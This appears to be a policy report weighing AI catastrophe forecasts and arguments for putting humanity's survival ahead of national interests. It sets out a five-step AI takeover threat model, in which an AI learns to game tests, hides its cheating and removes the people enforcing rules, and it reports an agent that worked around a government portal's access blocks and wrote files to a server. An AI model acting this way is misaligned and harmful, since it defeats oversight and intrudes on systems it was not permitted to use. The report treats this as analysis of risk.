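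*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates, from May and June 2026. The institute's panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
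| Experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment (no deadline) | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment (no deadline) | 10% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

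The rows measure different things. Permanent AI rule over a healthy human population counts as a catastrophe in the researchers' surveys but not in the panel's. A war with AI weapons that killed a billion people would count only in the panel's if the survivors rebuilt. The panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is the higher of the two common thresholds for a global catastrophe.

Some alarming headlines are based on a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In a study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds, reading each other's reasons in between. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. The study counted a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or some comparable harm as a catastrophe, according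 to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A loss of 100 billion dollars is a hundredth of the financial loss in the lower of the usual thresholds.

Despite these problems, analysts use the numbers. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, draw on the researcher surveys to justify setting the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent in their model of an AI race.

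### A warning about the next three years

Several well-informed people think the risk is much higher and more imminent than any of these medians imply. Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

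Christiano told the audience that he has no mathematical model and that any number is a subjective opinion (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). If companies developed AI as fast as they could, he would put the risk at something like a coin toss, but he expects them to go slower and the risk to be much lower. In September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three. By mid-November his figure for the next year was about 10 per cent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

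He changed his mind mostly because of the speed of recent progress. On a test of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, AI did under 2 per cent acceptably a year ago and does around 40 per cent now. He also thinks AI did more for mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and he fears the same could happen in AI research.

A few researchers give even higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years unless governments regulate AI or developers slow down together.

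### How people could lose control of AI

Christiano's account of how a takeover could happen starts with ordinary training, and one can set it out in five steps.

1. Developers train an AI by rewarding it for high scores on tasks. Sometimes the easiest way to score well is to cheat, for example by tampering with the test instead of fixing the software. The AI gradually learns to pursue the score and not what its developers wanted.
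2. The developers penalise the cheating they catch. This makes honest work more attractive, but it also rewards cheating that they fail to catch, so the AI may learn to hide it.
3. Companies hand AI research over to AI. Each generation helps build the next, progress speeds up, and people can no longer follow the work. They have to rely on some AI systems to check others.
4. Companies and governments give AI systems more and more access to computers, money, factories and weapons, because anyone who holds back risks falling behind.
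5. The AI systems come to treat rules, and the people who enforce them, as obstacles to a high score. By now they are strong enough to remove the obstacles.

Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports Christiano's argument about rewards, concealment and obstacles, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument about AI research and the disadvantages of holding back. Neither argument depends on the AI being conscious or hating anyone. People might die as a side effect, for instance if AI systems did nothing to keep the planet habitable.

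Researchers have seen plenty of evidence for the early steps, and companies are attempting the third. The last is a conjecture. Since all five have to happen, moderate disagreements about each step become large disagreements about the overall probability. Someone who gives every step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, gets 3 per cent overall, while someone who gives every step 80 per cent gets 33 per cent.

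### What the sceptics dispute

The third step is the most contested, because Christiano's short deadline depends on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the danger seriously but lists David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what might be the strongest opposing pieces. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so more and more AI researchers might be needed just to keep progress steady. The slowest part of the work also limits the rest, so an AI that designs experiments a hundred times as fast still has to wait for computers to run them.

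Two reports from November 2026 differ on how much AI progress has sped up. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. OpenAI then studied its own work with a similar measure and found only a small increase. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report and that OpenAI published richer data. It adds that recent progress has also depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue.

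Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object mainly to the fourth step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventions change the world only as fast as organisations adopt them, which took decades with electricity. They think people can use the delay to build in limits on what AI may do without permission. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

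Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says predictions of imminent AGI are wrong. He thinks they have mainly advertised AI companies and convinced the White House that the technology is vital to national survival.

Events of the past year have counted against the sceptics who expected AI to stall on hard problems. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Doubts about runaway acceleration have held up better, since the best public data show only a modest effect. Slow economic change is less reassuring than Hanania suggests, because the kind of takeover Christiano describes would require rapid adoption by AI companies and armies, which are among the keenest users of AI. The sceptics give good reasons to doubt a three-year deadline but weaker reasons to feel safe until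 2045.

### Misuse

Loss of control occurs when AI systems do what no person wants, whereas misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses them to cause harm. A terrorist group might use AI to design a virus, a criminal gang might use it to break into hospitals' computers, or a president might use it to watch and arrest opponents.

The remedies for misuse and loss of control also differ, and they can conflict. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would pose little risk of escaping control, but it would be very useful to a terrorist. Governments can deter or arrest human attackers, but an AI that has escaped control may have nothing they can threaten.

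AI researchers worry more about misuse than about powerful AI with badly set goals. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, about 70 per cent thought that dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of badly set goals. Misuse also fits more easily into ordinary national security because there is an enemy. A defence ministry that hears of AI-designed weapons may well decide to build better ones, which would not prevent a loss of control over AI and might bring it closer.

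### The breach of an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website during an internal OpenAI test. The agent had to find information about public spending on medicines. When a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent "found a way around those blocks," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

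After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed their behaviour and found on 11 August that an agent had also hacked an Australian government health portal. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said the delay after discovery was due to checking the facts. Prime Minister Albanese said his government would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

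The damage was slight. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, the portal was an old system that held nothing sensitive, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Nothing in the public account suggests that the agent sought power, hid what it had done or resisted attempts to stop it. No one has published how it got in, so outsiders cannot judge how much skill the break-in took.

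The breach is good evidence for the first of the five steps but no evidence for the last. Nobody told the agent to hack anything. It was trying to answer a question, and when it met a refusal, it worked around it, as Christiano expects systems trained on scores to do.

The incident also shows that a country can be harmed by an AI system it did not build, buy or ask for. Australia could not have prevented the harm by limiting its own AI development, just as Tuvalu's low emissions do not protect it from rising seas. The Australian government depended on an American company to tell it what had happened, and the company did so a month after finding out.

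### How firm the two sets of forecasts are

Climate forecasters base their models on physics and can test them against past climate, and independent groups get similar answers. UNEP's and the Climate Action Tracker's forecasts for 2100 differ by at most 0.2°C when they make the same assumption about policy. AI researchers disagree much more. In the December 2024 survey, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. If climate scientists disagreed by the same ratio, some might expect another 0.1°C of warming and others another 2.5°C.

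AI forecasters have no equivalent test. They can check their predictions of benchmark scores, which have tended to be too low, but this gives little evidence about whether a more capable AI would turn against people. Cotra's calculation came closest to a physical model, but it still depended on a guess about how much computing power AGI needs.

The contrast between climate and AI forecasts is smaller for harm. Forecasts of climate deaths are much less precise than forecasts of temperature, and estimated dates for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation vary by thousands of years. Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is a personal judgement, like the AI estimates. In the same book, he put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at 1 in 10. The hundredfold difference reflects only one person's view, but he used the same definition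 and deadline for both risks.

Forecasts of AI risk also depend more than climate forecasts do on what governments do in the next few years. Even a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels would change the temperature in 2045 by only about 0.2°C, whereas the institute's experts think rapid AI progress by 2030 would make a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely as slow progress would. The same experts think there is an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the low estimates therefore probably assume that governments will act, and a government that cites them as a reason to do nothing would weaken that assumption.

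## The case for putting the survival of humanity first

Since the 1950s, some scientists, politicians and scholars have argued that governments should put the survival of humanity before the security of their own countries. They first applied the argument to nuclear war, and others have since extended it to climate change and AI. The usual argument is that even a government that cares only about its own people should protect humanity, because its people would die with everyone else. There is also a moral argument that governments should care about foreigners and future generations for their own sake.

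### From the hydrogen bomb to existential risk

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons. They wrote as members of the human species rather than of any nation or creed. The best authorities they knew of said that a war with hydrogen bombs might spread enough radioactive dust to kill everyone, though none called that outcome certain. Since neither side could win such a war, the signatories wanted governments to ask how to prevent it instead of how to win it.

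The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that banning hydrogen bombs would not be enough. If war broke out, both sides would start building them again, because a side that held back would lose. Governments would therefore have to give up war itself and accept "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". A ban would still be a useful first step, since each side would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if it believed the other had disarmed. The manifesto suggested that people failed to grasp the danger partly because the word "mankind" was too vague and abstract to make them feel that they and their own children were at risk.

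Common security, an answer to the security dilemma, requires less of states. A commission of politicians and diplomats from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and non-aligned countries proposed the idea in 1982. Its chairman, the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, presented it to the UN General Assembly in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982). He argued that no country can defend itself against a nuclear attack, however many weapons it has, so even enemies "can survive only together". In *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues more generally that a country's safety depends partly on how its potential enemies react to what it does, so in the long run it cannot make itself safe by its own military decisions.

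Palme accepted that every nation has a right to a secure existence. He asked governments to aim for military parity with their rivals instead of superiority, and to keep negotiating about weapons even when a rival behaved badly in other matters. Forty years later, the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* added climate change and pandemics to nuclear war as threats to human survival.

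Toby Ord gave more weight to the distant future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that humanity could survive for billions of years but has been able to destroy itself since the invention of nuclear weapons. In a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he recommended taking the perspective of humanity as a whole. The first stage of his "grand strategy for humanity" is to reach existential security. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security?* describes this as a state in which the total existential risk across all time is low.

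This goal is very demanding because small risks add up. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe within a thousand years. According to the post, people would have to hold the risk to 1 in 100 trillion a year to keep the total at about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

### Sears's framework

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, used the same phrase for a kind of policy. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) starts from the two models that governments already had. National security protects states, and human security protects individuals from dangers such as violence, hunger and disease. Sears thought both had serious limitations against threats to civilisation as a whole, and that national security thinking could make these threats worse. For example, a government that sees AI as a contest with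 an enemy has a reason to rush its development.

The table compares Sears's alternative with national security as governments usually practise it.

| | National security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | The state and its citizens | Humankind |
| From what? | Mainly hostile states and armed groups | Threats of human origin that could bring down civilisation or cause extinction |
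| By what means? | Armed forces, alliances and deterrence | A wide range of capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
| Through which institutions? | Each state, with its allies | States and global political institutions |
| Over what period? | Years or decades | Generations |

The framework covers only threats that people cause, so it leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes. Restraint is one of its means because states can reduce a danger they create by doing less of what causes it, and resilience is there in case restraint fails. With AI, restraint might mean an agreed limit on how powerful a system anyone may train, and resilience might mean hospitals and power grids that keep running after a cyberattack. Sears counted the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, which makes it easier for climate change to qualify.

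Sears also drew on securitisation theory, which explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. Leaders persuade an audience that something it values faces a threat to its existence, and the audience then accepts measures it would reject in ordinary politics, such as conscription or censorship. Sears wanted governments to act with this urgency on behalf of humanity.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that under this framework, whoever decides what humanity is and what threatens it also decides which emergency powers are necessary. A few strong states could then present their own interests as everyone's. Emergencies could also become permanent, because an invasion eventually ends, but a risk is only a possibility of harm, and there is always another one to guard against. Their example is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), which they read as leading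 to global surveillance and preventive policing.

Defenders of the framework have a partial answer, since mutual restraint would bind strong states as well as weak ones. One of the manifesto's signatories, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, saw the problem in 1955 and added a note that any limits on sovereignty must be "agreed by all and in the interests of all". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* also offers a little evidence about which kind of language encourages emergency powers. It analysed 25 statements about AI from government agencies, scientific and technical organisations and the media. Statements about specific adversaries tended to justify extraordinary measures, while statements about risk tended to favour prevention through ordinary regulation. This is the opposite of what Hobson and Corry's argument would suggest, but the sample is small and covers statements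 rather than policies.

Protecting humanity probably requires more power when more people can create the danger. Inspectors can check a few hundred large data centres without watching anybody's home. If engineers learned to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, inspection would have to be much more intrusive to provide the same level of safety, and Hobson and Corry's fear would be much harder to answer.

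### Does the power of self-destruction change what security means?

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), Sears argued that, for every state, the means of destruction available in a given period determine which ways of protecting people can work. City walls, for instance, protected a town until attackers had good enough cannon. States still protect themselves by war, the threat of force and the balance of power, and still believe that each must look after itself. According to Sears, these practices no longer suit a world in which humanity can destroy itself.

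Sears's central concept is survival interdependence, the idea that whether one country's people survive depends on what other countries do. An eighteenth-century king could lose a war, and even his kingdom, without endangering anyone on another continent. Today a conflict between two nuclear powers could kill people in countries that took no part in it. He concluded that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity, and that this is true for every state, whatever its leaders believe.

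The political scientist John Herz wrote in 1957 that national interests were bound to recede behind humanity's common interest in survival, "or at least compete with" it. Uchaev (2021), in *The Anthropocene Consensus*, quotes Herz and finds that this has happened only in part. Preventing nuclear war became a special priority for Moscow and Washington, but each has kept looking for ways to make itself safe on its own.

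Hobson and Corry ask whether national security is obsolete or whether people only wish it were. In 2022 the Ukrainian government had much better reason to fear Russia's army than human extinction, and the existence of weapons that could kill everyone did not make Russian tanks less dangerous. Sears showed that national defence is no longer enough to ensure survival, but many states still find it necessary.

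### The argument premise by premise

Sears and those who agree with him share an argument that one can set out as follows.

1. Some dangers could destroy or cripple all societies.
2. No state can protect itself from these dangers alone.
3. A state cannot survive if humanity does not.
4. Each state's security policy should therefore give the common danger priority.

Nuclear war fits the premises well. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes a war game in which American researchers played out a US-China conflict over Taiwan 15 times. Three of the games ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. No missile defence could reliably prevent those casualties, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in countries that had not been attacked.

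The first premise requires only that a danger could reach every society, not that it probably will. AI meets this condition if loss of control is possible at all, since AI systems able to overpower the United States could overpower any other country too. The dispute is about how likely loss of control is. According to climate forecasts, warming of about 2°C by the mid-2040s will hurt every country, but no forecast suggests that it will cripple every country. For climate change, the premise is plausible only in the worst cases, such as warming well above 3°C later in the century or a drought that helps to start a nuclear war.

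The second premise is partly true of climate change. No country can stop the warming alone, since even the largest emitter produces well under half of the world's emissions. But a rich country can protect itself from many of the effects, for example by buying grain abroad when its own harvest fails. Tuvalu can't afford such protection on its own, so the premise is more fully true of Tuvalu than of Norway.

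It is harder for states to protect themselves from AI. The Australian government could have secured its Medicare portal better, but better passwords and firewalls would do little against AI that is more capable than the people defending the system.

A few leading countries might still hope to protect themselves alone. If American companies built a superintelligence that they could control, the United States might use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. But the companies would have to solve the problem of control first and in a hurry, while rivals tried to do the same. If they failed, their own country would be the first harmed.

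Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, since a state needs living citizens. Belfield (2023), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes from it in the tribute *Nathan Sears* that "existential security is national security". The premise rarely applies to climate change, however, because humanity will almost certainly survive it. A Norwegian minister has to consider instead whether Norway could survive if many other states failed. It might well survive, but with more refugees, less trade and a greater danger of war. The state of Tuvalu, by contrast, could disappear while humanity as a whole did fine, so an argument about the survival of humanity gives other governments no reason to save it.

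The third premise applies fully to loss of control over AI. The danger to the state is even wider than the danger to humanity, because AI systems that took power but left people alive would still end every state's independence. A government that valued sovereignty above all else would have reason to fear this outcome as much as extinction. The premise supports action against misuse of AI much less strongly, because a state could survive an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of its people, as states have survived epidemics before.

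### Why the premises do not settle the priority

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. A state can survive only if humanity does, but it must also avoid being conquered. To decide which deserves priority, a government has to know how likely each disaster is, how much its policy would change the odds, and how bad each would be.

Suppose officials believe that racing to build superintelligence carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction, and that stopping unilaterally carries a 20 per cent chance that a rival will dominate their country. If they consider domination a quarter as bad as extinction, the two options are equally bad. If they consider it half as bad, they should race, and if a tenth as bad, they should stop. People can therefore agree on every premise and probability and still disagree about what to do.

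Those who put humanity first would choose a low figure for domination, and they have a good reason. Unlike extinction, conquest usually leaves most people alive, and later generations can undo it. Prussia, Austria and Russia removed Poland from the map in 1795, but it regained independence in 1918. But a dictatorship armed with superintelligence might be impossible to overthrow, making domination permanent too. That would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so the argument for humanity does not always favour stopping regardless of what a rival does.

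Uchaev tries to avoid such comparisons. He argues that survival is the precondition of freedom, justice, tradition and everything else people value, so it must be an absolute value by which they judge all the others. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how much money to divert from other goals to survival. He concludes that global security comes before national security and that sovereignty cannot be absolute.

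Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, disputes that survival is a self-evident goal of politics. She cites the scholar Bill McSweeney, who grants that people have to be alive to do anything but says this makes survival "primary" only in an uninteresting sense. People also need food to do anything, yet no government spends its whole budget on farming. Real policies change the chance of survival only slightly and use resources, so the questions that Uchaev wants to set aside still have to be answered. *Climate change and global security* lists two of them, how much security and at what cost, among the questions any security policy has to settle.

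Considine worries mainly about what people do in the name of survival. States with nuclear weapons present them as the final guarantee of national survival, so they try to stay alive by threatening to kill tens of millions of people and perhaps everyone. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Considine argues that once leaders treat survival as beyond question, they can use it to justify anything, including nuclear war.

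People who put humanity first can reply that Considine's best examples concern the survival of states, and that they share her objection to those. Protecting humanity could not justify a nuclear war that might end it, but it could justify other extreme acts, such as bombing a country that refused to stop training a dangerous AI. Her criticism is therefore strong against Uchaev, who treats humanity's survival as an absolute value, and much weaker against Palme, who wanted rivals to negotiate and did not deny their right to a secure existence.

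### The moral argument

The arguments so far apply even to a selfish government. The moral argument rests instead on the premise that every person counts equally, wherever and whenever they live.

How much a government should spend to prevent extinction can depend enormously on whose lives it counts. Suppose a country of 50 million people could reduce the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 at a cost of $20 billion, and its government will pay up to $1 million to save a life. If the government counts only its own citizens, the measure saves 5,000 lives on average and is worth $5 billion, so national self-interest alone does not justify paying for it, even though extinction threatens every citizen. If it counts all 8 billion people now alive, the measure saves 800,000 lives on average and is worth $800 billion, or forty times the cost. If it also counts 100 billion people who might live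 later, the measure is worth $10.8 trillion.

Uchaev credits Ord with showing that many moral traditions, not only those that add up lives, can support protecting the survival of humanity. A conservative might see protecting humanity as a duty to ancestors, who built institutions and works of art for their descendants to keep. A religious believer might see it as care for something that people did not create and have no right to destroy.

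The part about future people is the most controversial. Some philosophers believe that a person who is never born loses nothing, so extinction is terrible for those who die but not for the generations that would have followed. Anyone who accepts this should leave the 100 billion out of the example, but the measure would still be worth forty times its cost. Lewis-Jones also notes that the interests of present and future generations may conflict, since the living would pay for safety that mostly benefits others. Whether a government may ask this of its citizens depends on its particular duties to them, which many defenders of the national interest put first.

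The moral argument supplies most of the reasons to act on climate change that self-preservation cannot. Undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, which account for most of the deaths in the World Health Organization's estimate, kill mainly in poor countries. A rich northern government that counted only its own citizens would ignore nearly all of these deaths. The moral argument also does not depend on the dispute about people who are never born, because most of the people warming will harm after 2050 will exist whatever governments decide, and many are already alive.

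The word "humanity" can, however, hide differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. Hobson and Corry object that it makes everyone sound equally exposed and equally to blame. Considine points out that states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and that the people who lived near the test sites have already experienced nuclear harm. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952 at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Marshallese, who built no nuclear weapons and have emitted very little carbon dioxide, now also face losing their drinking water to rising seas.

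Sears came to accept much of this criticism. In 2020 he wrote to Belfield that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference", and that different communities may fear different threats and want different remedies. But equal concern for everyone does not imply equal blame, because if every life counts the same, those who endanger the most lives bear the most blame.

*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post that collects his abstracts, describes a later paper on the great powers in which Sears asked which of eight leading states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He found that only the United States, Russia and China could, and discussed the greater responsibility that comes with that capacity. On this account, a policy for humanity would demand the most from three governments, each of which regards at least one of the others as a military threat.

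## The case that states will put national interests first

People who say that national interests come first may be predicting that governments will put their own countries first, whatever anyone tells them, or making the moral claim that they ought to. Someone could accept the prediction and regret it, or think that governments owe everything to their own citizens and complain that they often neglect this duty. The White House combined the two claims when it called national self-interest both natural and just.

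### From anarchy to relative gains

Realists have the most developed argument that states will put national interests first. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its modern form. As his fellow realist John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumed that states are the main actors in world politics, with no authority above them, and that they want most to survive, which means guarding their sovereignty. He deduced that states would watch the balance of power closely and try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals.

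Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, gave a fuller version with five assumptions.

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some military means of hurting the others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends, and intentions can change quickly.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though they make mistakes, partly because rivals have reasons to mislead them.

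Under these assumptions, even a state that isn't greedy or aggressive has to prepare for an attack, because a neighbour is able to attack and might want to, and there is no police force to call. Waltz called this a "self-help" system. States in it form alliances, but they don't rely on them for ever. Britain and France had been West Germany's allies for decades when Germany reunified, and both immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany.

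The concern with relative gains follows from self-help, because a state's military strength depends on how it compares with its rivals. A country with 500 tanks is safe next to a neighbour with 100 but not next to one with 5,000. Suppose an agreement would add $100 billion a year to country A's economy and $300 billion to country B's. Both would gain, but if each spent 5 per cent of the extra income on its armed forces, B's annual military budget would rise by $10 billion more than A's, so A may refuse to sign. Fear of cheating is a further obstacle, and it is greatest in military matters, where a state that cheats may gain enough of an advantage to defeat the other before it can catch up.

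Realists disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks the safest position is to dominate everyone else, so states take whatever power they can get without too much risk or sacrifice. Defensive realists, including Waltz, think states mostly want to preserve the existing balance of power. A defensive realist could imagine the United States and China settling for parity in AI if each could be sure of it, while Mearsheimer's view implies that each would try to dominate.

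Mearsheimer's latest restatement, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), covers 226 years of competition between great powers. India's World quotes its central claim as "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". His theory's five assumptions do not support a claim that strong. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that three of them (uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders) are either untenable or too weak for the conclusion, depending on how one reads them. For example, Belgium cannot be certain that the Netherlands will never invade, but Belgian ministers do not worry about it. The uncertainty assumption is true if it means that certainty is impossible, but it gives states only some reason to compete, and how much depends on how likely an attack is.

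### Why a shared danger need not change the argument

Waltz did not share Nathan Sears's belief that the power to destroy humanity had changed what security requires of every state. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called nuclear weapons the greatest change in modern history, and perhaps in all history, in how states deal with one another. He argued that they had decisively changed how some states protect themselves, but that each state still had to look after itself because there was no authority above them.

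One can make the same argument about climate change and AI. States facing drought or a possible loss of control of AI still have no world police force, and Washington still does not know what Beijing intends. A government that comes to believe in the shared danger therefore has to worry about its rival as well.

States do unite against a common enemy, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany, although the Cold War began shortly after Germany's defeat. A common danger unites them less strongly, because a state can let others pay to reduce it and gain an advantage over them. Cooperation on AI is harder still, since the technology that creates the danger may also be a source of military power.

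In *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, Dani Nedal, who taught nuclear politics at Carnegie Mellon University, explains how distrust narrows the range of deals that rivals will accept. Suppose two rivals can share a gain of 10. If each cares only about its own share, both would be better off with any split from 9–1 to 1–9. If neither will accept less than the other, only 5–5 remains, and they also have to agree on how to measure it. States may therefore fail to reach a deal that would be best for everyone, even when none of them disputes the danger.

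The realist argument is weakest at its fourth assumption, that states want above all to survive. If a shared danger threatens their survival more than any rival does, they have a realist reason for restraint. A realist can answer that governments see the rival's army today, whereas experts disagree about whether the catastrophe will ever come. This is a good answer while estimates vary as widely as they do for AI, but a realist who gives it concedes that the conclusion depends on the size of the danger as well as on anarchy.

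### Politics inside states

A state can neglect a shared danger even when it has no rival to fear, because its policies come from politicians who want to stay in office, companies that want to stay in business and voters who have other concerns. Realists usually treat the state instead as a single actor that looks after its own survival.

Terms of office are short compared with the time these dangers take to unfold. Emissions cuts made now will hardly affect temperatures before 2045, and the United States will have held five more presidential elections by then. Jenny adds that foreign policy officials define the national interest narrowly, as military strength, alliances and trade, and that this definition also biases them towards the short term.

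Voters do little to correct this. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians therefore have an electoral incentive to wait until a disaster happens before spending. Even voters who think ahead may give distant harm little weight. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would pay only $14 today to avoid $100 of damage in forty years. Nedal says that very few Americans take foreign policy seriously as an electoral issue because it seems remote from their next pay cheque.

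Organised industries have a political advantage over the general public. A measure might cost 50,000 miners $20,000 a year each and benefit 100 million other people by $15 a year each. It would be worth taking, because the country would gain $1.5 billion a year and lose $1 billion. But every miner would have a strong reason to campaign against it, while hardly anyone would campaign for it to gain $15.

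Industries can also influence what a government fears. Rendall and colleagues report that technology companies do much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of an AI race with China. They compare this with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. If they are right, some of the fear that realists attribute to anarchy comes from domestic lobbying.

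Nedal warns that making leaders more far-sighted could produce more conflict, depending on how they expect the future to turn out. For example, a president who looks beyond the next election may see that a rival could be stronger in 2045 and decide to act against it now.

These domestic causes change the prediction that states will put national interests first. Slenzok objects that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal, whereas economists would expect people to trade it off against other things they want. A government that lets an industry write its climate policy is putting that industry's interests ahead of the nation's and presenting them as national.

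### Governments as trustees

Evidence that governments are selfish cannot show that they should be, so the moral claim needs a different argument. In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer advises states to behave as his theory describes, but only because he considers it the best way to survive. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, objects that the theory sets limits on what states can do and offers policymakers little moral guidance about the consequences.

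The usual moral argument is that a government is a trustee for its citizens, who gave it money and power for their own protection and benefit. A trustee may not give away other people's property, however good the cause. A pension fund manager who gave the savings to famine relief could go to prison. A government is also answerable only to its own citizens, because foreigners cannot vote it out or take it to court for neglecting them.

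In *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), the philosopher Allen Buchanan describes and rejects what he calls the "discretionary association" view of the state. On this view, people form a state for their mutual advantage, as they might form a club, and the government is only their agent. The White House comes close to this view in its strategy when it describes the purpose of the American government as securing the natural rights of American citizens.

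The argument is a strong objection to some of what defenders of humanity ask for. In the earlier example of a $20 billion measure against extinction, a trustee would count only its own citizens' lives and refuse to pay. The trustee can say that if citizens want to do more, they are free to vote for it.

The main reply is that a trustee may not do on behalf of its clients what the clients may not do themselves. A family's trustee may refuse to give the neighbours money, but it may not poison their well to save on waste disposal. Buchanan goes further and argues that citizens have duties of justice towards people outside their state, which they can use their government to fulfil. Even without Buchanan's claim, the reply applies to most of the subject of this report. A country that warms the Marshall Islands or releases an AI agent that breaks into an Australian government portal is harming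 foreigners, not just declining to help them. At most, the trustee argument excuses a government from spending heavily to protect others from dangers it did nothing to create.

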